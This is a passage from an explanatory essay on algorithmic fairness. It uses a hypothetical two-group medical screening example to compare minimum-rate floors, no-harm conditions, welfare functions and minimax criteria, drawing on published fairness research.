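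The comparison fails because the people harmed wouldn't know it. Couples who can't get a licence know what they have lost, but an ill person whose flag the authority has withdrawn gets the same result as a healthy one and has no reason to complain until symptoms appear. If the authority announced the policy, A's members would know that 20 of them were going without a diagnosis, but not which 20. That might frighten them into action, or into leaving the programme for a private test. An untreated illness also may not be able to wait for a court's decision, as a marriage usually can.

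Even if the pressure worked, the authority would be using ill people's health as leverage without their consent. Some people would accept that for a large enough benefit to B, but they should first ask whether the authority has tried anything less harmful. Publishing the original screener's miss rates, 30% of ill people in B and 10% in A, would also create pressure for reform without leaving more ill people in A undiagnosed.

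## Adding a minimum standard or a no-harm condition

Publishing the miss rates would put pressure on the health authority but wouldn't oblige it to act. A binding rule would, and the rule needn't require equality. It could require the programme to find at least a certain share of the ill people in each group, or forbid any change that leaves a group worse off than some baseline.

### Minimum rates

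Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard, which they call a "minimum rate constraint". Developers decide which rate matters most, such as recall in cancer screening, and set a minimum that every group must meet. They may make one group's results worse only if that is necessary to improve another's.

One way to apply a floor is to set a separate threshold for each group in a finished model. The authority would get the levelled-up screener this way. The 110 extra people it flags in B have an average risk of about 18%, above the break-even risk of 13%, so B's total rises to 1,260 benefit points and A's doesn't change.

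The authority could also move closer to equal opportunity by withdrawing correct flags in A, because that narrows the gap in recall. If the rule instead requires recall of at least 80% in each group, withdrawing flags in A doesn't help, because recall in B is still 70%. A floor therefore removes this incentive to lower a group's recall, but it doesn't forbid it. The levelled-down screener meets a 70% floor, and an authority short of money might choose it to save on follow-up appointments.

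Mittelstadt and colleagues showed the difference on the Adult income data, where an unconstrained classifier gives positive decisions to a much smaller share of women than of men. They varied the thresholds for women and men and discarded every classifier that another one beat on both accuracy and fairness. When they measured fairness by how small the gap in selection rates was, the fairer the classifier, the fewer men it selected. When they instead measured it by the lower of the two groups' selection rates, the women's rate rose with fairness until it matched the men's, and then both rose together.

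In one version, they raised women's selection rate to match men's, which they left unchanged. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. In another, they again left men's rate unchanged but raised women's only to its level under ordinary demographic parity. This version was more accurate than ordinary demographic parity, which had lowered men's selection rate and accuracy. Women's selection rate was the same under both, so the men's losses had not led to more positive decisions for women.

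These results come from the model's training data. Mittelstadt and colleagues chose those data because noise in new data would have made the pattern harder to see, but a floor is useful only if it holds for new people. A threshold that barely meets the floor in training may well miss it on new data. Large image networks fit their training photographs so closely that they would meet any floor there, even if they performed badly on new photographs.

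### Floors and ceilings

The table shows which screeners would meet a minimum recall of 70%, and which would still pass if the authority also capped false alarms at 10%.

| | Recall (A, B) | False-alarm rate (A, B) | Floor only | Floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90%, 70% | 10%, 10% | passes | passes |
| Random | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | fails | fails |
| Flag-everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | passes | fails |
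| Levelled-down | 70%, 70% | 10%, 10% | passes | passes |
| Levelled-up | 90%, 90% | 10%, 20% | passes | fails |

The floor excludes the random screener, which none of the five fairness criteria could do. But it admits the flag-everyone screener, which leaves each group 700 points worse off than no screening. Zietlow and colleagues note that giving everyone a positive decision trivially achieves the highest possible minimum recall. Raising the floor to 95% recall would make matters worse, because only one of the five screeners, the one that flags everyone, would pass.

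The ceiling excludes the flag-everyone screener, but it also excludes the levelled-up one. B would have to make do with 1,130 points when it could have had 1,260. A ceiling of 20% would solve this problem, though only because the illness is fairly common. In a group of 1,000 people, if a share $p$ is ill, a screener that just meets a recall floor $r$ and a false-alarm ceiling $f$ is worth

$$1{,}000 \times [\,20\,p\,r - 3\,(1-p)\,f\,]$$

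benefit points. With a floor of 70%, a ceiling of 20% and a prevalence of 10%, the result is 860, so no screener that passes can leave the group worse off than no screening. If only 2% of the group were ill, the result would be −308, and the same limits would admit a harmful screener. To choose limits that reliably prevent harm, the authority therefore needs to know the prevalence in each group, the value of finding an ill person and the cost of a false alarm. Once it has those figures, it can calculate each group's benefit directly.

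Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging classifiers by accuracy in the worst-served group, because nobody can improve that figure simply by flagging more people. This suits their task of recognising attributes in photographs better than it suits medical screening. In the worse-served group, the original screener is 88% accurate and the levelled-up screener is 81% accurate. Flagging nobody would again beat both, with 90% accuracy. An accuracy floor of 85% would therefore rule out the levelled-up screener, which finds 20 more ill people in B, but would allow the authority to flag nobody and find no ill people at all.

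A floor can also do harm when a higher rate isn't better for the people concerned. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer drug with severe side effects. An untreated patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without side effects loses none. Treatment is worthwhile only for patients with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital already treats all of them. It treats fewer patients from a minority group because side effects are more common in that group.

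Baumann and colleagues use this case against demographic parity, but it works equally well against a floor on the treatment rate. If the floor were high enough, the hospital would have to treat minority patients who have, say, a 40% chance of avoiding side effects. Those patients would lose 0.48 of a year on average, compared with 0.4 if the hospital left them untreated.

Mittelstadt and colleagues think people should choose the floor case by case, by discussing which harms are acceptable and what resources are available to reduce them. That is reasonable, but the protection then comes mainly from the discussion, because the mathematical form of a floor doesn't guarantee that meeting it will help anyone.

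### No-harm conditions

A no-harm condition requires that no group do worse than it would under a chosen baseline, instead of setting a fixed floor. If the authority measures harm in benefit points, the flag-everyone screener fails this condition whether the baseline is the original screener or no screening.

| | Points (A, B) | No worse than the original? | No worse than no screening? |
|---|---|---|---|
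| Original | 1,530, 1,130 | yes | yes |
| Random | −70, −70 | no | no |
| Flag-everyone | −700, −700 | no | no |
| Levelled-down | 1,130, 1,130 | no | yes |
| Levelled-up | 1,530, 1,260 | yes | yes |

The two baselines give different results only for the levelled-down screener. The condition is easy to meet when the baseline is a bad status quo. Suppose the authority were already using the random screener, and a supplier offered one that found 12 ill people in each group instead of 10, with the same 90 false alarms. The new screener would harm nobody compared with the old one, but each group would still be 30 points worse off than with no screening.

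In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) developed a no-harm condition for medicine and other fields where it can be acceptable for a model to use sensitive attributes such as sex or ethnicity. This condition, which they call "rationality", requires that every group get predictions at least as accurate as a pooled model would give it. The pooled model is trained on everyone's data without using group membership. A second condition, "envy-freeness", requires that no group would get more accurate predictions from another group's model.

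In one example, the same features predict opposite outcomes in two groups of about 600 people. Group A is slightly larger, so a single model trained on both groups learns A's pattern. It misclassifies about 33% of A and 67% of B. A single model with equal accuracy in both groups would misclassify about 50% of each, no better than a coin toss. Training a separate model for each group reduces the error to 33% in both.

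The no-harm condition rules out the equal-accuracy model, because A would do worse with it than with the pooled model. But the condition offers B little protection, because B's baseline is so poor. A model that is wrong about 58% of B would satisfy both conditions, since B would do even worse with the pooled model or with A's model. Ustun and colleagues would not choose that model, because in their experiments they select, from the sets of models that pass, the set with the lowest error in the worst-served group. B's good result in this example therefore depends on that selection step as well as the no-harm condition.

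The two conditions are variations on those in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), which draw on the idea of envy-freeness from economic research on fair division. One of the original conditions uses a different baseline, requiring each group to prefer its own classifier to one trained to satisfy parity. In the example, this would limit the error to 50% in each group. B would be better protected because it could no longer get a model that was wrong 58% of the time, but A would lose its protection against an increase from 33% to 50%.

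### No-harm conditions in practice

Training a separate model for each group can harm a group that is too small to learn from. Ustun and colleagues therefore start with the pooled model and divide people step by step, for example by sex and then by age. They test the results on held-out data and discard any set of models in which some group's model does significantly worse for that group than the pooled model or another group's model.

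They tried this on five datasets and compared it with training a separate model for every group. A violation in the table is a statistically significant failure of either condition on new data.

| Dataset | Violations, separate model for every group | Violations, step-by-step method | Largest gain in accuracy for any group, step-by-step method | Change in accuracy gap, step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
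| Income (Adult) | 1 | 0 | 10.0 points | +1.9 points |
| Sleep apnoea | 0 | 0 | 30.8 points | −6.8 points |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 3 | 0 | 2.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Lung cancer | 1 | 0 | 2.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Violent crime (COMPAS) | 0 | 0 | 14.4 points | −8.4 points |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on two of the datasets. A parity rule would count this against the new models, even though the tests found no significant harm to any group. But such tests rarely detect moderate harm in a small group, because the group provides too little data. Ustun and colleagues call their approach "optimistic" because it assumes that a set of models is harmless until there is evidence of harm.

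Three years later, *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) turned the two conditions into a check, called "fair use", for any model that uses group membership. The principle is that people who disclose personal information should get better predictions in return. A developer can run the check by training one additional model that leaves the information out.

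Such checks are needed because a model can improve on average while getting worse for particular groups. In a test for sleep apnoea, adding sex and age reduced the overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women aged 60 or over and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

One cause is that a simple model adds the effects of sex and age separately. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with invented data in which all the young men and older women are ill, while all the young women and older men are healthy. A model that adds risk for being young and for being female will flag all 24 young women, and be wrong about every one. But it makes 24 errors in total, while a generic model that flags nobody makes 50, so a developer who looked only at total errors would prefer the model that uses sex and age.

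The problem was common in real medical data. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the standard way of adding group information to clinical models on six datasets. On four of them, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in error rate. The simplest remedy is to use the generic model for any group that does better with it.

They applied that remedy to a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Including race and sex had raised the error by 2.7 percentage points for Black men and by 1.9 for men who were neither Black nor white. Going back to the generic model for these groups removed the harm. But for Black men, a model trained only on their data would have had an error 15.6 points lower than the generic model's. A developer who stopped once no group was worse off than the baseline would have missed most of the possible improvement.

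Another limitation is that these conditions usually measure harm by predictive accuracy. The levelled-up screener gives B 130 more benefit points, but it counts as harming B because its accuracy there falls from 88% to 81%. Suriyakumar and colleagues let developers choose another measure, such as how reliable the risk scores are, and acknowledge that in some settings people don't prefer more accurate predictions.

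### Equality combined with a baseline

Baumann and colleagues suggest keeping the demand for equality but also requiring that each group do at least as well as it would with no fairness requirement. They say this would prevent leveling down the better-off group.

Their wording has the opposite effect, because it requires equal expected benefits as long as "none of the groups is better off" than without the requirement. Taken literally, with the original screener as the baseline, that condition allows the levelled-down screener and even the random one, since neither makes anyone better off. It would also forbid the authority from improving results for B. They presumably meant "worse off", since only that would have the effect they describe. Baumann's later thesis also says "better off".

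Even with the correction, the proposal is ambiguous. If equality and the baseline are both required, no screener passes. A must keep its 1,530 points, so B would need 1,530 too, but the best feasible classifier gives B only 1,260. If equality is required only when it harms nobody, the authority can ignore equality here, and the rule does not rank the levelled-up screener above the original.

A third version would require the authority to make the gap as small as possible without harming either group. Of the five screeners, the authority would choose the levelled-up one, which has a gap of 270 points instead of 400. But this rule can also block improvements. Suppose the levelled-up screener weren't available, and better data would allow the programme to find 10 more ill people in A and 5 more in B without extra false alarms. A would gain 200 points and B 100, so the gap would grow to 500.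 The authority would have to keep the original screener, and both groups would miss out on a benefit, which is the same fault the baseline was supposed to fix.

### What levelling up costs

The levelled-up screener flags 450 people and the original flags 340, so the clinics would have to provide almost a third more follow-up appointments. Mittelstadt and colleagues openly describe levelling up as deliberately producing more false alarms in disadvantaged groups and paying for the additional follow-up.

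Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, estimated the cost of protecting a better-off group in environmental policy. They asked which of 459 coal-fired power plants in the United States should have scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide emissions. Installing scrubbers at every plant would cost about $49 billion. The data covered deaths in 2005 among people enrolled in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, in about 35,000 postal areas.

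Most scrubbers would reduce deaths in both poorer and less poor areas, but the less poor areas would gain more. The policy that Kim and colleagues call fair keeps this difference small, partly because the less poor areas gain less than they would under a policy that maximised total benefit.

Kim and colleagues then guaranteed that the less poor areas would gain at least as much as they would if the government spent 20% of the full cost to maximise total benefit. To meet this guarantee, a fair policy needed a larger budget, at least 30% of the full cost. When they based the guarantee on a budget of 50%, the fair policy needed at least 60%. In both cases, the remaining disparity was larger than without the guarantee.

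The exact increase is uncertain because, above 20%, Kim and colleagues tested budgets only in steps of 10 percentage points. The true minimum in the first case could lie anywhere between 20% and 30%, and an extra 10 points would cost about $4.9 billion. They also treated installation costs as known and didn't calculate margins of error for the policies. In one respect, their problem is harder than the screening example, because pollution spreads and each scrubber affects both kinds of area, while a health authority can lower the threshold in B without affecting A.

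Money can't always remove the limit. Suppose there are only enough specialists to follow up 340 people. The authority then couldn't use the levelled-up screener, but it could still move some appointments from A to B. Suppose 8 of the 55 people with the least certain flags in A are ill, while 12 of the 55 people next in line for a flag in B are ill.

| | Original | After moving 55 flags |
|---|---|---|
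| Ill people found (A, B) | 90, 70 | 82, 82 |
| False alarms (A, B) | 90, 90 | 43, 133 |
| Benefit points (A, B) | 1,530, 1,130 | 1,511, 1,241 |
| Total points | 2,660 | 2,752 |

A loses 19 points and B gains 111. Recall is now 82% in both groups, which satisfies a floor of 80%. Mittelstadt and colleagues' rule would permit the change, because B can't gain unless A gives up appointments. A no-harm condition that uses the original screener as its baseline would forbid it, because it rules out any change that takes even one point from A. When a good is scarce, such a condition protects the group that already has more of it.

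That is hard to justify if the group got its larger share unfairly. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention American college sports, where prestigious men's teams have long received much more money than women's teams. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every team at that level. They agree with Brake that some levelling down may be necessary to find a standard that doesn't depend on male privilege. A no-harm rule that took the men's current budgets as its baseline would prevent this levelling down.

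### Where the law forbids separate thresholds

The methods described so far mostly give groups separate thresholds or models. Ustun and colleagues limit their proposal to fields where it is legal to use sensitive attributes in prediction, and think parity is more appropriate in areas such as hiring and sentencing. US lenders may not let race or sex affect their decisions, so they can't level up by lowering the threshold for one racial group. But the limits vary by attribute, and Suriyakumar and colleagues note that credit scores may include a person's age group.

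An employer can still meet a minimum selection rate without separate thresholds, but doing so adds more errors. In the earlier certificate example, selecting all certificate holders gave selection rates of 60% in group 1 and 20% in group 0. Suppose the employer must select at least 40% of each group. If the employer could use group membership, it would accept 20 more people from group 0, adding 16 errors. If it couldn't, it would have to accept a quarter of all applicants without certificates, 20 from group 0 and 10 from group 1. That would add 24 errors and raise the selection rates to 70% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. But no certificate holder would lose a place, whereas halving the gap with the fewest added errors meant rejecting half of them.

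*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a way to train separate classifiers without knowing anyone's sensitive attributes. The method forms its own groups and aims to give each group a classifier that is more accurate for that group than the other groups' classifiers are. In the paper's experiments, it achieved better fairness and accuracy than methods that had the sensitive attributes.

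Even if a classifier works without data on race or sex, an auditor needs those data to check whether each group benefits. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore recommend collecting information on race and ethnicity even when the model won't use it, and telling people that it will only be used to evaluate the model's performance.

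## Judging classifiers by a welfare function

Even when an auditor knows how each group fares, someone has to decide how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. A welfare function is a formula that does this by combining the benefits to everyone affected into a single score. The decision-maker then chooses the option with the highest score.

### Equal welfare can be equally bad

A smaller change would keep the demand for equality but apply it to benefits instead of error rates. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, and Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, independently proposed criteria that require equal average welfare across groups.

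| | Points (A, B) | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,530, 1,130 | 400 |
| Random | −70, −70 | 0 |
| Flag-everyone | −700, −700 | 0 |
| Levelled-down | 1,130, 1,130 | 0 |
| Levelled-up | 1,530, 1,260 | 270 |

Three of the five screeners pass, and two of those leave both groups worse off than no screening would. If the authority chose the passing screener with the most points, it would level down. Any criterion based only on gaps between groups has this problem, whichever quantity it compares.

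Both papers show that demographic parity and equal opportunity are already forms of welfare equality. Demographic parity counts every positive decision as worth 1 to the person who receives it. Equal opportunity counts a positive decision only if the person has the condition or would repay the loan.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also show how a regulator can hurt the group it wants to protect by misjudging what people value. In a scaled-up version of their example, groups C and D each have 2,100 loan applicants. In C, 1,400 applicants have a 75% chance of repaying and 700 have a 25% chance. In D, 700 are certain to repay and 1,400 are certain to default. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends to 1,400 people in C and 700 in D.

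Suppose that everyone values a loan equally, which makes D the disadvantaged group. The regulator imposes equal opportunity instead, and by that standard C is behind, because the bank approves only 86% of C's good borrowers but all of D's. The bank could close the gap by lending to the 700 riskier applicants in C, which would cost it 875, or by refusing 100 good borrowers in D, which would cost it only 100. It chooses the second, so D gets 600 loans instead of 700 and C gets no more than before.

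In this model, the disadvantaged group can lose only if the regulator is wrong about which group is disadvantaged. If the regulator is right, everyone in that group who would have received a loan without the rule still receives one. The regulator therefore doesn't need exact welfare values. If its estimates could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.2, it will still identify the disadvantaged group correctly as long as one group's estimated welfare is more than 1.44 times the other's.

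The guarantee protects only the disadvantaged group, so it still allows levelling down the other group. The main model also assumes that no type of borrower loses on average from getting a loan. That assumption fails in Liu and colleagues' model of credit scores, where approving people who are likely to default can hurt them.

### The sum, priority and maximin

A welfare function looks at levels as well as differences. If $a$ and $b$ are the benefits to A and B, three common functions are

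$$\text{sum} = a+b \qquad \text{priority} = \sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b} \qquad \text{maximin} = \min(a,b)$$

The sum gives a point the same value whoever receives it. Taking square roots gives priority to the worse off, similar to the view Parfit contrasted with equality. Giving B another 100 points adds 1.46 to the score if B starts at 1,130, but giving A another 100 adds only 1.26 if A starts at 1,530. Under maximin, the score depends only on the worst-off group.

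| | Sum | Priority | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelled-up | 2,790 | 74.6 | 1,260 |
| Original | 2,660 | 72.7 | 1,130 |
| Levelled-down | 2,260 | 67.2 | 1,130 |
| No screening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | −140 | undefined | −70 |
| Flag-everyone | −1,400 | undefined | −700 |

All three functions rank the levelled-up screener first. The sum and priority also rank the original above the levelled-down screener, because any loss to A lowers the score unless B gains enough to make up for it. Maximin gives these two the same score because B has 1,130 points under both, so maximin alone doesn't count levelling down as a loss.

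When the worst-off groups are tied, the usual remedy is to compare the next-worst-off group, a rule economists call leximin. Here that group is A, which has 1,530 points under the original screener and 1,130 under the levelled-down one, so the original ranks higher. The authority could also break the tie by the total, or exclude Pareto-dominated options before comparing the rest.

Adding up square roots doesn't work if a group has negative points, because a negative number has no real square root. Adding a constant to every group's points would solve that but could change the ranking. Suppose one option gives the groups 2,400 and 500 points, and another gives both 1,300. The equal option scores higher, 72.1 against 71.4. If we add 1,000 points to every figure, the unequal option scores higher, 97.0 against 95.9.

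Priority is supposed to depend on how well off people are, but benefit points measure only what the programme does for them. If B's members were much healthier and richer than A's, giving B priority because it gains less from screening would help people who are better off overall.

Baumann and colleagues give a simpler version of priority, which allows negative numbers. They multiply the worst-off group's benefit by a weight $k$ above 1 and add the other group's benefit:

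$$k\times\min(a,b)+\max(a,b)$$

With two groups, this formula can give the same rankings as the moderate egalitarian formula, which subtracts 0.6 of the gap from the total. Subtracting 0.6 of the gap gives the worse-off group's points a weight of 1.6 and the better-off group's a weight of 0.4, which is equivalent to setting $k$ at 4. An egalitarian and a defender of priority may therefore choose the same screener even if they disagree about why it is better. Their choices can differ if the egalitarian subtracts more than the whole gap, because the better-off group's points then count negatively and levelling down can raise the score.

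### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) justifies welfare functions with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Someone choosing between classifiers imagines being one of the people the chosen classifier will judge, without knowing which one. A person equally likely to be any of the 2,000 people in the screening programme could expect 1.40 points from the levelled-up screener, 1.33 from the original, 1.13 from the levelled-down one and −0.07 from the random one.

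Those averages give the same ranking as the sum. Heidari and colleagues assume that the person is also averse to risk, so that a gain matters less to someone who already has a large benefit. If $b_i$ is the benefit to person $i$, and all benefits are positive, they add up

$$\sum_i b_i^{\alpha} \qquad \text{with } 0<\alpha<1$$

The square root is the case where $\alpha = 1/2$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the plain sum, and lowering $\alpha$ gives more weight to the worst off. As $\alpha$ goes to negative infinity, the ranking approaches leximin, provided the signs are adjusted so that more benefit still counts as better.

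In one of their examples, a model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8. Another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of inequality favours the first model, although four of the five people would do better under the second and the other would lose only 0.02. A welfare function that averages the square roots of the benefits favours the second model, by 1.00 to 0.89. Neither model Pareto-dominates the other, so a no-harm condition could not decide between them, but a welfare function can. The result depends on how averse to risk the person choosing is, and maximin would choose the first model.

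Heidari and colleagues look for the most accurate classifier that achieves a minimum level of welfare, rather than maximising welfare alone. They tested this on the COMPAS data. They valued a correct prediction at 1, an undeserved favourable prediction at 1.5 and an undeserved unfavourable one at 0. As they raised the minimum, inequality between individuals and the gaps in error rates between racial groups both fell. Being male counted against a defendant at first, but in his favour once the minimum was high enough.

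These improvements are less impressive than they sound, because on that scale a favourable prediction always helps the person who gets it. Welfare is therefore highest when everybody gets one, which also removes every gap in error rates. A stricter minimum moves the classifier towards that result. The same method wouldn't lead to flagging everyone in the screening programme, but only because someone has included a 3-point penalty for each false alarm.

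### Minimising the worst group's error

Machine-learning researchers have developed maximin mostly for error rates. They call it minimax, because maximising the worst-served group's accuracy is the same as minimising its error. A minimax classifier serves every group at least as well as any available classifier with equal error rates. If one of those is wrong about 12% of every group, the minimax classifier's error can't exceed 12% in any group, because minimax selects the lowest possible worst-group error.

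*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) treats the search as a game between a learner and a regulator. The learner trains a classifier, the regulator gives more weight to groups with high error, and the learner trains again. After many rounds, the method makes each decision with a classifier picked at random from those it has produced. Making a decision doesn't require knowing anyone's group, and the groups may overlap.

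On the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and sex, the minimax method had an error of about 32.5% in the worst-served group and as low as 29.5% in others. A method that equalised errors, using the same type of classifier, had an error of 38–39% in every group. Even the group with the highest error under the minimax method therefore had an error about 6 percentage points higher under the equalised one. These figures come from the training data, so the difference for new defendants could be larger or smaller.

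In a second test, on bicycle rentals in Seoul, the groups were seasons. Equalising errors made predictions worse for autumn and winter without improving them for spring or summer. A lender's or hospital's data could have the same pattern, and there the worse predictions could harm people.

In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) apply minimax only to classifiers that no other classifier Pareto-dominates. They predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes, and divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they survived.

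| | Accuracy, all patients | Average of the eight groups | Worst-served group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The ordinary classifier did well overall because most patients survived, but it did poorly on patients who died. Minimax raised the worst group's accuracy by more than 53 points and lowered overall accuracy by 13 points. When Martinez and colleagues then adjusted the decisions to equalise accuracy, the gap between groups narrowed further, but the worst group's accuracy didn't improve and the average across groups fell by 6 points.

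Including survival in the definition of the groups changes which classifier minimax selects. In the screening programme, if the groups were just A and B, minimax would select flagging nobody, which is wrong about only 10% of each group. Minimising only missed cases would lead to flagging everyone, as Diana and colleagues point out. If we instead split A and B into ill and healthy people, minimax selects the levelled-up screener, because its worst group error is 20%, compared with 30% for the original and levelled-down screeners, 90% for the random one and 100% for flagging everyone or nobody.

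That result still depends on a hidden value judgment. In each group, one percentage point of error is one person among the ill and nine people among the healthy. If the authority compared the two percentages directly, it would give one missed illness the same weight as nine false alarms. With 20 points for finding an illness and 3 for a false alarm, the true ratio is a little under seven, so the approximation is good here. It could be poor for a rarer disease or a more dangerous follow-up test.

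Equality and maximin can lead to different lending decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues compare an egalitarian objective (equal refusal rates) with a "Rawlsian" one (a lower refusal rate for the worst-served group). They prove that giving more weight to the Rawlsian objective never lowers any group's approval rate, whereas the egalitarian objective can lower the advantaged group's. In their main simulation, the egalitarian objective raised the minimum credit score for white applicants from about 600 to 700, while the Rawlsian one left it almost unchanged.

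The choice of objective also affects whether fairness pays for the lender in the long run. Under the Rawlsian objective, it can pay if disadvantaged applicants on whom the lender would just break even become, on average, less costly to it when approved than when refused. Under the egalitarian objective, the lender's gain on those applicants must also outweigh its loss on the advantaged group. Refusal rates, however, are only a crude measure of borrowers' welfare.

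### High scores that hide harm

Maximising a welfare function can leave one group worse off than it would be with no screening. Suppose a new screener would be worth 2,900 points to A and −50 to B. Its total of 2,850 exceeds the levelled-up screener's 2,790, so the authority would adopt the new screener if its welfare function were the sum.

Giving priority to the worst-off group rules out this screener in that comparison, even with a weight of only about 1.05. But priority doesn't always rule it out. If the authority could choose only between this screener and no screening, the weight would have to exceed 58 for no screening to be the better choice, so someone who cared ten times as much about the worse-off group would still accept B's loss.

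Maximin would choose no screening, because the worst-off group then has 0 points instead of −50. But A would give up 2,900 points to spare B a loss of 50, which seems a very large sacrifice. The authority might do better with a third option, such as offering the new screener only to A. This would give A 2,900 points and B none, so leximin would rank it above no screening. It may still be hard to justify to B, particularly if the developers had never tried to make the screener work for B.

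If "no screening" is one of the options, maximin can't select a screener that leaves any group below zero, because no screening scores zero for every group. This guarantee disappears if the authority leaves that option out. Suppose a supplier offers only the random screener and the flag-everyone screener. Both the sum and maximin then select the random screener, which is harmful, but less so than flagging everyone. The list of options therefore has to include "no screening", with its own score.

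Methods that minimise error rates can't easily include the option of not deploying, because a programme that doesn't exist has no error rate. They return the best classifier in a set, even if it is bad. The authority has to compare that classifier with not deploying separately, using benefits, and has to work out what would happen without the programme. If doctors would otherwise examine everybody in person, then under the results assumed earlier, not deploying would be worth 1,630 points to each group and would beat all five screeners.

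Protection against falling below zero still allows other losses. Moving 55 flags from A to B, as the authority might do if appointments were scarce, would give A 1,511 points and B 1,241. All three functions rank this above the original screener, but a no-harm condition would forbid it because A loses 19 points. The functions' ranking seems better here, because B gains almost six times what A loses and A is still better off than B.

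### Values, comparisons and people outside the groups

The most common complaint about welfare functions is that somebody has to invent the point values. If a false alarm subtracted 6 points instead of 3, the original screener would total 2,120 and the levelled-up one 1,980, reversing the ranking. An authority could therefore choose the screener it prefers and then set a penalty that ranks it first.

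Choosing a welfare function does require value judgments, but so does choosing a parity criterion. As Baumann and colleagues explain, a regulator who requires equal opportunity in lending assumes that a loan is equally valuable to everyone and that only people who will repay have a claim to one. The regulator also ignores what happens to people who default. When a welfare function states a penalty for false alarms, patients and doctors can at least dispute it.

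A range of values for the penalty is often enough to choose a screener. The levelled-up screener has the highest total of the five screeners for any penalty between about 0.3 and 4.4 points, so people who disagree about whether the penalty for a false alarm should be 1 point or 4 can still agree on the screener. No positive penalty makes the levelled-down screener better than the original. If the reasonable values lie on both sides of 4.4, the authority should say that the choice is uncertain.

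A deeper objection is that benefits to different people may not be comparable. Hossain and colleagues note that research on dividing resources usually avoids averaging people's utilities because they may be on different scales. They reply that the benefits of a classifier can often be measured on a common scale, such as money or the chance of getting the outcome a person prefers. This reply is more convincing for two borrowers with similar incomes than for a patient who dreads surgery and one who doesn't.

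We can make some rankings without comparing welfare between people. The levelled-down screener is worse than the original for A and the same for B, so it ranks below the original however we convert A's points into B's. The other rankings are also fairly robust here. If a point were worth twice as much to B as to A, ranking by the sum would still put the levelled-up screener first and the levelled-down one last. The maximin ranking would change more, because A would become the worst-off group under the original and levelled-up screeners, which would tie at 1,530. Leximin would then rank the levelled-up one higher.

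Hossain and colleagues propose another criterion, group envy-freeness, which doesn't require comparing one group's welfare with the other's. A classifier meets it if each group's members, judging by their own preferences, are on average at least as happy with their own decisions as they would be with the other group's. Averaging still requires a common scale for the benefits to people within each group. The criterion suits targeted advertising, where people want different things. But it allows equal harm, because if the same lottery decides for both groups, neither has reason to envy the other's results.

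Classifiers also affect people they don't classify. Heidari and colleagues give the example of a high-risk defendant whose release benefits the defendant but harms the public. Their welfare function counts only the people the system makes decisions about, so it would leave out that harm. The obvious solution is to include everyone affected in the calculation. For example, the levelled-up screener gains 130 points over the original but needs 110 more follow-up appointments. If each extra appointment takes more than about 1.2 points away from other patients, the original has the higher total.

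Adding people to the welfare function is harder under maximin. The public is so large that its average loss from one released defendant is tiny, but a particular victim's loss may be enormous. The result could therefore depend on whether the victim counts as one member of a large group or as a separate person.

Some wrongs aren't, or aren't only, losses of welfare. Each group gets 0 points whether the health authority closes the programme because it would rather screen nobody than pay to screen B properly, or because the money has run out. The functions give these decisions the same score, though the first insults B's members. Baumann and colleagues also acknowledge that their welfare-based framework leaves out entitlement theories such as Robert Nozick's, on which a distribution is just if people acquired what they have by just means.

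One could subtract points for insults and violated rights, but the size of the deduction would be little more than a guess. It seems better to rule out some options before comparing the rest, as courts and hospital ethics committees do. A welfare function can, however, account for some wrongs that parity ignores. The fictional system that turned elderly people into food became fairer by that measure as it selected more groups at similar rates. Under a welfare function that assigned any plausible value to being killed, not deploying the system would score much higher.

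### Whether parity still has a role

If an authority has a good welfare function, requiring parity as well can't raise its score, because a constraint only removes options. If the best option satisfies parity, the constraint changes nothing, and if it doesn't, the authority has to choose a worse one.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues make the stronger claim that constraints of this kind typically lead to Pareto-dominated policies. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues had argued the same about causal definitions of fairness in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (2022). Dominance here takes into account the goals of a policy as well as the results for each group. In university admissions, for example, a policy is dominated if everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer another available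 policy.

In the COMPAS comparison by Diana and colleagues, which used real data, every group had more errors under equality than under minimax. The comparison doesn't show how often this happens. In general, minimax guarantees only that no group need do worse than under equal errors, so some groups may do equally well under both.

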